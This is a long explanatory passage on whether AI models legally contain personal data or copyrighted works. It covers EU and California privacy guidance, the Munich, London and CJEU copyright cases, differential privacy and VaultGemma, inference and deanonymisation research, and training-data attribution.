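In its draft, the EDPB accepts that the answer can vary between holders but limits how they can exploit this. A service provider that only follows a customer's instructions is treated as being in the same position as the customer. A contract that forbids identification does not count as a legal prohibition, and even a real prohibition may not count if there is evidence that people ignore it. The EDPB also expects AI agents to make identification cheaper and faster, which undermines Hamburg's argument about disproportionate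 effort.

The CNIL adds that a system may be treated differently from the model inside it. If users can't reach the parameters, and filters and access limits make extraction very unlikely, then using the system may fall outside the GDPR. The provider must always test this with attacks. For a model that has memorised some personal data, the combined guidance would probably work out as follows:

| Holder | What the holder can do | Probable status |
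|---|---|---|
| The developer | Find people in the training data and prompt for them | Personal data |
| Someone who downloads the parameters | Enter any prompt, as often as they like | Personal data |
| A cloud company that runs the model for a customer | Follow the customer's instructions | The same as for the customer |
| A firm that uses another company's locked system to sort invoices | Submit invoices and receive a category | Possibly outside the GDPR, if attacks on the system fail |

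The same parameters can therefore be personal data for the company that supplies the invoice system but not for the firm that uses it. This difference disappears once a developer publishes the parameters, because the firm could then download them and ask the model about anyone.

### California's wording

California's legislature addressed the question in AB 1008, which amends the California Consumer Privacy Act. The legislation tracker BillTrack50 dates its enactment to 28 September 2024. Under the amendment, personal information can exist in physical formats such as paper, digital formats such as video files, and "abstract digital formats". The last group includes compressed files and "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information", as quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*.

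The bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, compared language models to data compression, according to Mondaq's *California Legislature Clarifies Privacy Obligations For AI Models*. She worried that a business could escape the law by using a model to compress personal information. The trade association CCIA (2024) joined others in asking the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it was "inaccurate and misleading" to describe an AI system as a format for personal information.

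The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed an earlier version that instead named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The change matters because a system with a search tool can output a phone number that its weights don't contain, and a filter can block one that they do. Under the enacted wording, personal information *can* exist in such systems, but a system isn't itself personal information just because it can output a name. The wording also doesn't specify how to show that a system contains a particular person's information.

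If Mara lived in California, the amendment might do little for her. The state's privacy agency noted in a memo on the bill that the Act does not treat "publicly available information" as personal information (CPPA, 2024). The bill's earlier version would have stopped developers from applying this exception to data they had scraped in bulk from websites, but the legislature dropped that clause. Mara's phone number came from three public web pages, so a developer could argue that it was never personal information under the Act, whatever its format.

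## What have copyright courts said about whether a model contains its training material?

Regulators and scholars have argued, mainly in opinions and papers, over whether a model contains personal data, while copyright owners have taken a closely related question to court. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, report more than a hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright. A few judges have already had to decide whether a finished model still contains a song or a photograph.

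If a model contains a copyrighted work, a company copies the work every time it copies the model, for instance when it installs the model on a new server. That holds even if the company trained the model lawfully in another country. If the model doesn't contain the work, the copyright owner can complain only about the training and particular outputs. Mara's rights over a model's parameters likewise depend on whether they contain her phone number.

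### Lyrics and pop songs in Munich

GEMA, the German collecting society for songwriters, composers and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken". The judgment by the Munich Regional Court (LG München I), *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o included all nine. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a song's lyrics were, how the chorus went, and what the first verse was. Without searching the web, ChatGPT returned the lyrics with some changes.

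Some of these questions were put to custom versions of the chatbot, which GEMA's lawyers had set up with a note saying that the chatbot knew every song lyric and could reproduce each one in full. The note may have helped, but it contained none of the lyrics, so the words must have come from the parameters. In this respect the evidence is better than much of the research on contact details, where the prompt often reveals most of the answer.

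The court held in November 2025 that the models contained the lyrics and that this was a reproduction under German copyright law. A reproduction needs a physical form through which people can perceive the work, directly or indirectly. The court found that the models' parameters meet this requirement, even though nobody can locate a separate record of the lyrics among them. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the judges considered it irrelevant that the model stores a work as probabilities, because EU copyright directives require a broad reading of "reproduction".

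Those probabilities were often close to 100% for each token of the memorised text, according to Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*. If a verse has 60 tokens and the model gives each one 99%, the chance of getting the whole verse word for word in one try is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. GEMA argued that even the remaining uncertainty comes from outside the model. A finished model always computes the same probabilities from the same input. Separate software then picks a token partly at random, and OpenAI could switch that randomness off.

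OpenAI relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them automatically for patterns. The court accepted that the exception covers copies made while compiling training data, but found that it does not cover the copies that training leaves in the model, because these do more than prepare an analysis. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs. A user who provokes an output may become responsible for it instead, but merely asking for a song's lyrics does not count as provoking the output.

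In July 2026 the same chamber largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, whose model generates music. The case concerned six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and Suno did not dispute that it had trained on them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that relatively simple prompts were enough to reproduce the songs. According to the law firm CMS, Suno argued that the outputs came mainly from GEMA's own prompts.

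Music made the storage question harder, because Suno's software discards information before training begins. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports that the software cuts a recording into segments of roughly 10 to 50 milliseconds and keeps only approximate values for features such as volume and timbre. The court nevertheless found a reproduction in the model, and compared the process to MP3 and JPEG compression. An MP3 file also discards much of the recording but is generally considered a copy of the song.

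The MP3 comparison answers the argument that losing detail prevents copying well, but it doesn't describe a model as a whole. An MP3 encoder keeps a compressed version of every song, but a model retains a few works almost intact and very little of most others. The comparison therefore has to be shown to hold for each work separately. In *Suno* the judges did this by comparing the music themselves, and refused the company's requests for expert evidence.

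Besides ruling on memorisation, the court in the Suno case applied American law to the training in the United States and rejected Suno's fair use defence, as the law firm SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) explains. Neither Munich judgment was final in August 2026, when Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) described the OpenAI case as pending before the Munich Court of Appeals.

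### Photographs in London

A week before the OpenAI judgment, the High Court of England and Wales described a model's weights very differently. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. Getty originally claimed that both the training on its photographs and the model's outputs infringed its copyright, but it dropped these claims by the end of the trial. It had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that it probably happened in the United States.

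Getty was left with a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an "infringing copy" that someone else may have made. It argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy because making the model's weights would have infringed Getty's copyright. The law firm William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty did not claim the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any of them.

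The judge, Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that offering the weights for download in the UK counted as importing them, and that if they were an infringing copy, Stability would have had reason to know it. But she held that the weights were not an infringing copy, because they neither were nor contained a copy of any photograph. In a passage that the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, she called them "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

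In December 2025 the High Court judge gave Getty permission to appeal. Her ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), calls the meaning of "infringing copy" for an AI model a novel question of pure law on which reasonable lawyers may differ. She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its other claims, so that nobody could later suggest she had decided them. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* still listed the appeal as pending in May 2026.

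A win for Getty on appeal might not settle whether models contain their training material. The Court of Appeal could accept that a model is an infringing copy because of how the developer made it, without finding that the model contains any photographs.

### The first case at the EU's highest court

The CJEU received its first case on generative AI from a court in Budapest. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accuses Google of training its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproducing them in the chatbot's answers. Two of the Hungarian court's four questions concern training. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. An Advocate General proposes a solution, which the CJEU's judges are free to reject.

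Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. Nothing shows that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and in his view the press publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, which training is not. He still discussed training for completeness, and the CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives his view that the exception for text and data mining generally permits it. The developer must have had lawful access to the works. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), this rules out obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

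The Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*|

 discussion of training treats "the trained model in itself" separately from the copying that happens before and during training. The press release reports no conclusion on whether the finished model is a copy. Szpunar also warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are only provisional, so even a clear answer there would carry limited weight.

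His view of the exception is hard to reconcile with the Munich judgments, under which it doesn't cover works the model has memorised. He could still think that models contain copies, because an exception is only needed where somebody has copied something. The judges began deliberating after he delivered the opinion and have not yet ruled. If they follow his advice, they will leave the questions about training unanswered.

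### Do the rulings conflict?

Much of the difference between the Munich and London rulings comes from the evidence and the claimants' arguments. The Munich judges could compare the lyrics the model produced with the originals. In London, Getty had dropped its claim about outputs and did not argue that the model stored its pictures. The works also differ. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and popular lyrics appear in the same form on many websites, while most stock photographs probably appear far less often. GPT-4o could therefore contain "Atemlos" even if Stable Diffusion contains no ordinary Getty photograph.

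The statutes also differ. The German court applied a right that EU law defines as covering reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part", while the English judge interpreted a British provision about importing infringing copies.

A real disagreement remains if one reads the English passage as claiming that no model's weights can store a work because they are the product of learned patterns. That claim would be wrong, because training adjusts the weights in the same way whether a model is memorising a lyric or learning grammar. Learning something therefore doesn't rule out storing a copy of it.

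A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, make the fullest case that a model can contain its training material. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that data. They argue that such a model is a copy of the data in the sense copyright law uses. Memorisation happens during training, and a user who later gets the text out only reveals it. They also insist that not all learning is memorisation, so their argument doesn't make a model a copy of everything in its training data.

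Critics of the OpenAI judgment think it stretches the law. Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the court undermined the purpose of the mining exception by treating incidental memorisation as infringing reproduction. The Wolters Kluwer blog post *Copyright in Formaldehyde* says that the court misunderstood machine learning. These objections have force against the claim that all training is copying, but they are much weaker when a chatbot recites a lyric on request. Wyczik's concern about the exception is also about whether a copy should be lawful, which is a separate question from whether it exists.

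The harder cases lie between a lyric the model reproduces on the first request and a passage that would take billions of attempts to extract. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to take a functional approach and find a copy in the model only if the work is straightforward to extract. They call this unsatisfying as policy but the most likely outcome under current law. (Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the American cases.) This approach would also make the answer depend on how hard somebody tried to extract the work, a weakness it shares with the retrievability test for personal data.

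### From expression to facts about people

The Munich court's reasoning about format applies fairly well to personal data. The Hamburg authority's argument about word fragments would apply equally to the song "Atemlos", but the court found the song in the parameters. The court's judgment doesn't bind data protection authorities, who have to decide whether information relates to a person, but it undermines the claim that splitting information into parameters removes it.

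Mara could also use GEMA's method by switching off web search, asking a chatbot for her phone number and comparing the answer with the real one. A match would be weaker evidence than GEMA's in one way, because a verse is long enough to make a chance match practically impossible. But if the model already has her area code, a random guess at the other seven digits would be right only once in ten million tries, so a match would still be convincing.

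Small errors in a model's output can matter more for personal data than for copyright. A lyric with a few wrong words can still infringe copyright, but a phone number with one wrong digit wouldn't show that the model had retained the right one.

Copyright and data protection law differ most in what they protect. Copyright protects an author's expression and leaves the facts free to use. Szpunar applies the same principle to news, where the publisher's right covers an article's form of expression but gives no monopoly over the events reported. Data protection law covers the facts themselves if they are about an identifiable person.

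| What a model may retain | Copyright | Data protection |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's phone number or job title | Not protected | Covered |
| The wording of her blog post | Protected, if original | Covered while someone can identify her as the author |
| A newspaper's profile of her | The wording belongs to the newspaper or journalist | The facts about her are covered |
| What thousands of texts say about the drug | Not protected | Not covered |
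| A guess at her income | Not protected | Covered once someone makes it |

A developer can often avoid a copyright claim by making its chatbot paraphrase, but that doesn't help Mara if the paraphrase still gives her address. She would have no say if the newspaper licensed its profile of her to the developer for training, but the developer would still need a legal basis for processing the data about her. The exception for text and data mining can also allow the copying of her blog post without settling whether the developer may process what it reveals about her health.

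The two laws may also draw the line for extraction in different places. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing Mara's number at each attempt. A copyright court that looked for straightforward extraction might well find that a work with those odds was not in the model. Under EU data protection law, the test is which means somebody is reasonably likely to use, and a thousand automated requests cost little. A copyright claim resembles an erasure request in one respect, since GEMA had to prove its case for each of the nine lyrics, and proof that a model had memorised one song was no evidence that it had memorised another.

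## Can the line be drawn by the difference one person makes?

The results of most tests of what a model contains depend on how hard the tester tries to extract it. Differential privacy avoids this by setting a limit, before training begins, on how much any one record can affect the result. It offers the most exact answer yet to where a person's data ends, which is that whatever an organisation would have learned without her data is not hers. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith defined it in 2006 for statistics drawn from databases, and researchers later adapted it to training models.

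### The smoker and the study

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, explains the idea with the example of Mary, a smoker. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurer raises her premiums. The finding harms her, but it would have harmed her just as much without her data in the study. It also helps her, because she joins a programme to stop smoking. Differential privacy does not prevent such harms or benefits. It guarantees only that taking part will make almost no difference to what happens to her.

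Dwork compares a study that includes Mary's data with one that doesn't, so the general finding cancels out and only her own contribution remains. A more obvious standard would compare what an outsider knows about Mary before and after the study, but no useful study could meet it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which deals with the US census, points out that by this standard anything a reader learns from the data is a privacy violation, even that smoking causes cancer. Someone who already knew that Mary smoked would learn something about her health from that finding.

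This is the difference test in mathematical form. Mara's blog post is like Mary's medical record, since a model would know almost as much about the drug without it. Mara's phone number is her own data because no model would know it without her pages.

### The definition

Differential privacy applies to procedures that involve chance, as training does. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

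Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be the set of models that complete a certain sentence with Mara's phone number. The inequality must hold whichever of the two datasets contains the extra record. Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ, and delta (δ) adds a tiny allowance.

If ε is 2, an outcome that has a 1% probability without Mara's record can have a probability of at most about 7.4% with it, ignoring δ, because e² is about 7.4. At an ε of 0.1, the limit would be 1.1%. At an ε of 5, it would be 148%, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 100%.

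The protection an ε of 2 gives Mara depends on what she wants to hide. If a stranger thinks there is a 50% chance that her page was in the training data, studying the model can make him at most 88% sure that it was, which is a weak guarantee. But a random guess at a ten-digit phone number has a one in ten billion chance of being right, and training on one page with the number raises this to at most 7.4 in ten billion.

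If ε were zero, no record would make any difference. Removing the records one by one would never change the result, so a model trained on the whole web would be no better than one trained on nothing. Any model that learns something must therefore allow each record some influence, and somebody has to decide how much. Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question, and adds that privacy loss builds up over a lifetime. If ten developers each train a model on Mara's page with an ε of 2, the combined limit is 20.

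Differential privacy has an advantage over an extraction test because a better prompt or a cleverer attack can't break its guarantee. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states the rule that no later computation on a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the original data. Differential privacy also limits the difference that any possible example can make, tested or not, whereas a leave-one-out memorisation score measures the difference that one example made.

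### One record or one person

The definition protects a single record, but a person may appear in many. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee et al., 2022) gives the limit for a group of k records as k × ε. Suppose Mara's job title is on forty pages. If each page is one record and ε is 2, the limit for all forty is 80, which allows a probability to change by a factor of up to e⁸⁰, a 35-digit number. Including those pages in training could raise the model's chance of giving her job title from 1% to near certainty without breaking the guarantee.

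Her phone number is better protected, because it appears on only three pages and is very hard to guess. The limit for three records is 6, which allows the number's probability to rise about 400 times, to one in 25 million. The guarantee stops limiting the probability of a ten-digit number only at the twelfth copy.

Developers can instead make the protected unit a person, so that ε limits the effect of adding or removing everything she contributed, but many don't. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to generating synthetic data privately, reports that most papers on private synthetic text don't discuss the unit, which suggests that they protect single examples. The guarantee in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) explicitly covers one prompt, and it weakens for a person who contributes several.

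Person-level protection is practical when each text comes from a known account or device. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* announced a system in October 2026 for learning from data spread over many devices, with privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify. On the open web, a developer usually can't tell who wrote a page, and knowing the author would solve only part of the problem.

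Brown and colleagues explain why with an example in which Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced, and Bob tells Charlie. If a developer removes everything Alice wrote, Bob's message to Charlie still contains her secret. Removing Bob's replies to Alice as well doesn't help, because she took no part in his conversation with Charlie. They also found a case in the Enron emails, where an employee had sent his wife's social security number to a colleague. She didn't work at Enron, and a guarantee that covered everything each employee wrote would have treated the number as part of her husband's data.

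They also reject the idea that information becomes less private as more people repeat it. More than 300 journalists spent a year discussing the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore companies, before publishing anything. A model trained with differential privacy on their emails could still have learned the secret because so many emails repeated it. Counting copies is a reasonable way to find common knowledge about a drug, but it can't distinguish a public fact from gossip.

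Ideally, the unit would be the secret itself, so that adding or removing all mentions of Alice's divorce would make almost no difference to the model. But the developer would first have to find every mention, including indirect ones such as a question about custody of the children. Differential privacy was attractive because nobody had to decide which parts of the data were sensitive, and this approach would require someone to decide.

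The choice of unit matters a lot for Mara. The table below gives the highest probability that a model could answer correctly under an ε of 2 per unit, ignoring δ. It assumes that without her data the model would guess her number once in ten billion tries and her job title once in a hundred.

| What the model might supply | Unit: one page | Unit: everything one author wrote | Unit: everything about Mara |
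|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number, on three pages | 1 in 25 million | 1 in 25 million if three people wrote them, 1 in 1.4 billion if one did | 1 in 1.4 billion |
| Job title, on forty pages | No effective limit | No effective limit if many people wrote them | 7.4% |
| Knowledge of the drug | No effective limit | No effective limit | No effective limit |

The last column best matches the legal definition of personal data, which depends on whom the information is about. But no developer could apply it to everyone, because the president is also a data subject, and a model almost unaffected by all the text about him would not have learned who he is. The developer would have to exempt public figures, and differential privacy provides no way to decide who they are. The units would also overlap, since one newspaper profile may be about several people.

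Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people meant for the public. This would exclude a leaked email, even if anyone could read it online, but probably not Mara's job title on her employer's website. Developers would have to work out which of billions of pages were meant for the public.

### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training changes the parameters using a gradient averaged over a batch of text. The usual private method, called DP-SGD, adds two steps. It first computes a separate gradient for each example and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length C:

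clipped gradient = gradient × min(1, C ÷ length of the gradient)

It then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the noisy average to update the parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × (sum of clipped gradients + noise) ÷ batch size

Clipping limits even a very unusual page's pull on the parameters to C, and the noise then makes any one page's pull hard to detect. The model can still learn patterns that many pages share, because those pages' pulls add up while the noise stays the same size.

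*VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report on Google's private one-billion-parameter model, gives real values for these quantities. The average batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the noise in any one direction was typically about 0.6 × C. A thousand sequences in the batch that push in the same direction can contribute up to 1,000 × C, and the noise then hardly matters. A single sequence can contribute at most C, but noise of 0.6 × C wouldn't be enough to hide that, so the method also relies on choosing each batch at random. Training took 100,000 updates, and on average a sequence would have entered only about four of them, at times an attacker can't know.

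Accounting software adds up the privacy loss over all the updates. For VaultGemma, the total was an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion for each sequence. A sequence is a convenient unit, but it doesn't always match a document, because Google cut long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. If the training data included Mara's three phone-number pages seven times each, the limit on ε would be 42 instead of 6, and the guarantee for her number would be worthless. With two copies of each page, the limit would be 12 and the number would still be fairly safe, at about one in 60,000.

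### What private models keep and lose

Google ran the usual extraction test on roughly a million passages from VaultGemma's training data. It found no memorised passages, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. Given the guarantee, one would expect this result for passages that occur once.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested harder cases. They used 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, a non-private model trained on the same mixture of data. They couldn't check whether the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, and they had no control group of unseen text to show how many passages a model could complete without having trained on them. The result doesn't contradict Google's announcement of the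 model, *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), which says that the model essentially doesn't know a fact found in only one sequence but will generally be able to provide a fact found in many. The announcement also says that where data clearly maps to people, protecting users would be better than protecting sequences.

Private training greatly reduced the model's quality. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's much older GPT-2. The last two rows come from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026), which had each model write Wikipedia-style articles and measured the share of claims that the real articles supported.

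| Test | VaultGemma (1 billion parameters) | Gemma 3 (1 billion) | GPT-2 (1.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Articles on AI | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| Articles on science | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Part of the gap probably comes from Gemma 3's training recipe, which is newer than VaultGemma's. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma and is about twice its size, also did much better on the articles, at 49.4% and 50.3%. The largest relative loss is in trivia, where a model needs facts that few pages mention. This agrees with Feldman's theory that limits on memorisation reduce accuracy most for rare material.

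Google called VaultGemma the largest open model trained privately from the start, and no larger one seems to have followed by late 2026. Most of the later work applies the method to fine-tuning, which takes less computation. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) fine-tuned four models of one or two billion parameters on data that contained 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. It then prompted each model with the text that preceded each item.

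Without protection, Llama 3.2 1B produced 16% of the items it had seen five times and 95% of those it had seen twenty times. With clipping but no noise, it needed more repetitions, but it still produced every item it had seen fifty times. With clipping and noise at an ε of 5, the four models produced none of the items in 9,600 attempts. For an item repeated fifty times, the formal limit is an ε of 250, which guarantees nothing, so private training can protect people even when its formal guarantee is far too weak to be meaningful.

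Some of this protection came from the models learning less overall. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Llama's accuracy fell from 79% to 47%, and VaultGemma's fell from 54% to 32%, about the accuracy of guessing among three answers. The experiment also shows that private pretraining doesn't protect data added later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without clipping or noise, it produced 46% of the items it had seen fifty times.

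Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional place, to measure how common a fact must be before a privately trained model learns it. Trained without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes over the data. At an ε of 13 or below, it failed to learn even facts that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. VaultGemma learned many facts at a much lower ε, but it was trained on far more data and in far larger batches. So whether a model learns a job title from forty mentions depends on the developer's budget for data and computing as well as on ε.

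A privately trained model still generates text about things it hasn't learned. Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added during training spreads probability over more possible next tokens, including wrong ones, and that the models produced more false statements.

### Guessing from what everyone knows

All of this limits what a model learns from one record, but it doesn't stop someone from using what the model has learned from everybody else. In *Sensitive Disclosures under Differential Privacy Guarantees*, Han and Wang object that one can often learn about a person from the records of similar people, and that differential privacy simply assumes this doesn't violate her privacy.

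Language models turned this into a practical problem. *Beyond Memorization*, by Robin Staab and colleagues, tested how well they could guess personal attributes from 520 Reddit profiles. People first labelled eight attributes in the profiles, including age, income, occupation and place of birth, and the models then guessed the same attributes. In one example, a writer complained about waiting for a "hook turn", an unusual manoeuvre at junctions in Melbourne, and GPT-4 named the city. GPT-4 was the most accurate model tested, at about 85%. That figure measures agreement with the human labels, and only for attributes that the labellers felt reasonably sure of, so it doesn't show how much a model can work out about a person overall.

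Private training would not have prevented the guess about Melbourne, since thousands of pages describe the city's traffic rules. The guess also depended on the comment, which the researchers supplied in the prompt, and a guarantee about training data doesn't cover prompts.

*GraphProfiler* (2026) makes such guesses easier to use by identifying the posts behind each one. It reaches 86.7% on a benchmark with eight attributes and 84.6% on a second dataset. These figures are close to Staab's, but the tests differ, so they don't show whether models have improved. Removing the posts it identified reduced its success much more than removing the same number at random. Someone in Mara's position could use the system to find and rewrite the few posts that reveal her income, which would protect her better than having her pages removed from a training set.

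*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) moves from guessing a person's attributes to identifying the person. Its system uses a language model to extract details such as interests, writing style and accidental disclosures from a pseudonymous account, then matches them to a known identity. It works automatically on ordinary text and substantially outperforms adaptations of older methods. A pseudonym therefore protects people less than it used to, even if no model has memorised anything they wrote.

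### Is one person the right unit?

Two scholars argue that such cases show that measuring each individual's contribution is the wrong approach. The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, proposes that an organisation violates a person's privacy when it uses many other people's data to predict sensitive information about her, correctly or not, without her knowledge and against her will, in a way that could affect how others treat her.

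Mühlhoff points out that a willing minority can expose everyone else. Suppose 50,000 people tell a social network about their health, and the company learns which ordinary behaviours are correlated with depression. It can then estimate the risk for millions of users who told it nothing. Anonymising the volunteers' data doesn't protect those users, because the company needs only the pattern. Nor does the volunteers' consent, since they are consenting on behalf of strangers.

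The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that data protection law concentrates on what she calls the vertical relation, between a person and the organisation that collects her data. But much of the data's value comes from horizontal relations, between people who share some feature. In one example, a company collects pictures of some people's tattoos, and the police use the results to identify someone else as a gang member. Giving each person more control over her own data wouldn't fix this, so Viljoen wants democratic institutions to decide which uses of data are legitimate by weighing the interests of everyone affected.

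Suppose a model learns to guess income from phrasing by training on a million people's writing. If any one of them withdrew, its guesses would stay practically the same, so by the difference test none of them has contributed anything that matters. Yet if all of them withdrew, the model would lose the ability. Testing one person at a time therefore attributes the ability to nobody, even though it came entirely from these people's writing.

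But this doesn't make the ability Mara's personal data. If it were the personal data of everyone whose writing contributed a little, each of the million could demand its removal. Every patient whose records helped to show that smoking causes cancer could likewise demand the removal of that finding. Mühlhoff and Viljoen argue for collective decisions about what organisations may do with such knowledge, which doesn't require treating it as each contributor's personal data. A right to erasure is a poor tool for making those decisions.

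### Inference and its use

Ten researchers, including Dwork, Nissim, Smith and Desfontaines, defended the individual comparison in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* in 2021. They were replying to a paper on the US census, which was about to adopt differential privacy. That paper predicted the ethnicity of 5.8 million North Carolina voters from their surnames and where they lived. The predictions were as accurate with census data processed with differential privacy as with the older data, and the paper took this as a sign that the new method might not protect everyone's privacy.

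The ten researchers replied that the method had worked as intended, preserving a statistical relationship between names, places and ethnicity while protecting the people who had answered the census. If a doctor learns that a 40-year-old man smokes, she can conclude that he has a raised risk of cancer from a link that scientists discovered before he was born. Calling that a violation of his privacy would "define science to be a privacy attack".

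The reply is convincing as an account of the census data. But the researchers also say that the prediction isn't about the individual, because it changes if she moves house or changes her name. The formula isn't about any individual, but once somebody applies it to a named voter and writes down "probably Black", that entry is about her, and EU law would treat it as her personal data. A credit score also changes when the borrower moves, and people still consider it to be about him.

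If the knowledge is legitimate but using it can still hurt people, the obvious remedy is to regulate its use. Insurance law already does this in places. In 2011 the CJEU ruled that EU insurers could no longer charge men and women different premiums, although the statistics on accidents and life expectancy were real and remained available. Similarly, without suppressing the study, a law could forbid insurers to raise Mary's premiums because she smokes. The right to reasonable inferences that Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed would require a lender to justify an estimate of Mara's income before relying on it.

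Rules on use work only against users whom an authority can identify and inspect, so they will restrain a bank more easily than a stalker who runs an open model at home. Mühlhoff and the lawyer Hannah Ruschemeier have therefore argued for earlier controls that would limit a trained model to the purpose it was built for. A hospital that trained a model to detect depression could then not sell it to employers. This would work well for specialised models, but a general-purpose chatbot has no single purpose, and it can guess Mara's income with the same abilities that let it summarise her emails.

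## Can a model's output be traced to one person's contribution?

Developers have to apply differential privacy while they train a model. Training-data attribution is used afterwards to estimate how much particular training examples contributed to something the model has produced. If a chatbot correctly calls Mara a pharmacist, attribution might show whether the answer came from her employer's website, from other pages that mention her, or from texts about other people. Authors who want payment for their work and people who want their data removed need different estimates.

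### Retraining and its cost

The most direct method is a leave-one-out comparison, measured here by the loss on a single output:

effect of a page = loss on the output without the page − loss on the output with it

If the loss on "pharmacist" rises from 0.5 to 0.7 when the model is retrained without the page, the page had an effect of 0.2. But each retraining tests only one page. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.2 billion documents in the training data of one open model, so scoring them all would take about 3.2 billion training runs. Researchers therefore estimate the effects and retrain only to check a few of them. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, reports that even its checks took about 5,700 hours of computing time on graphics processors, the kind of chip used for training.

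### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a technique from statistics that avoids retraining. Instead of deleting a page, imagine reducing its weight in the training data by a tiny amount. Calculus shows how the trained parameters would shift, and how that shift would change the loss on a given output. Extending the same slope to full removal gives

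change in loss on the output ≈ (1/n) × g(output)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(page)

Here n is the number of training examples, and g(page) is the gradient of the loss on the page, which describes how training on the page changes the parameters. The gradient for the output, g(output), describes which parameter changes would make that output more likely. If the two gradients point the same way, training on the page helped produce the output, and removing the page raises the loss on the output.

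H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measure how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H shrinks the page's effect in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters there, and enlarges it where the loss is nearly flat. By this logic, Mara's blog post has little influence on what a model states about the drug, because thousands of other texts contain the same information, but it has more influence on whether the model outputs her phone number, which appears in no other text.

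Koh and Liang tested the formula on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, the estimates closely matched the effect of removing each image and retraining. But the derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Neither is true of a language model, since many parameter settings fit the data about equally well and developers stop training before reaching a lowest point.

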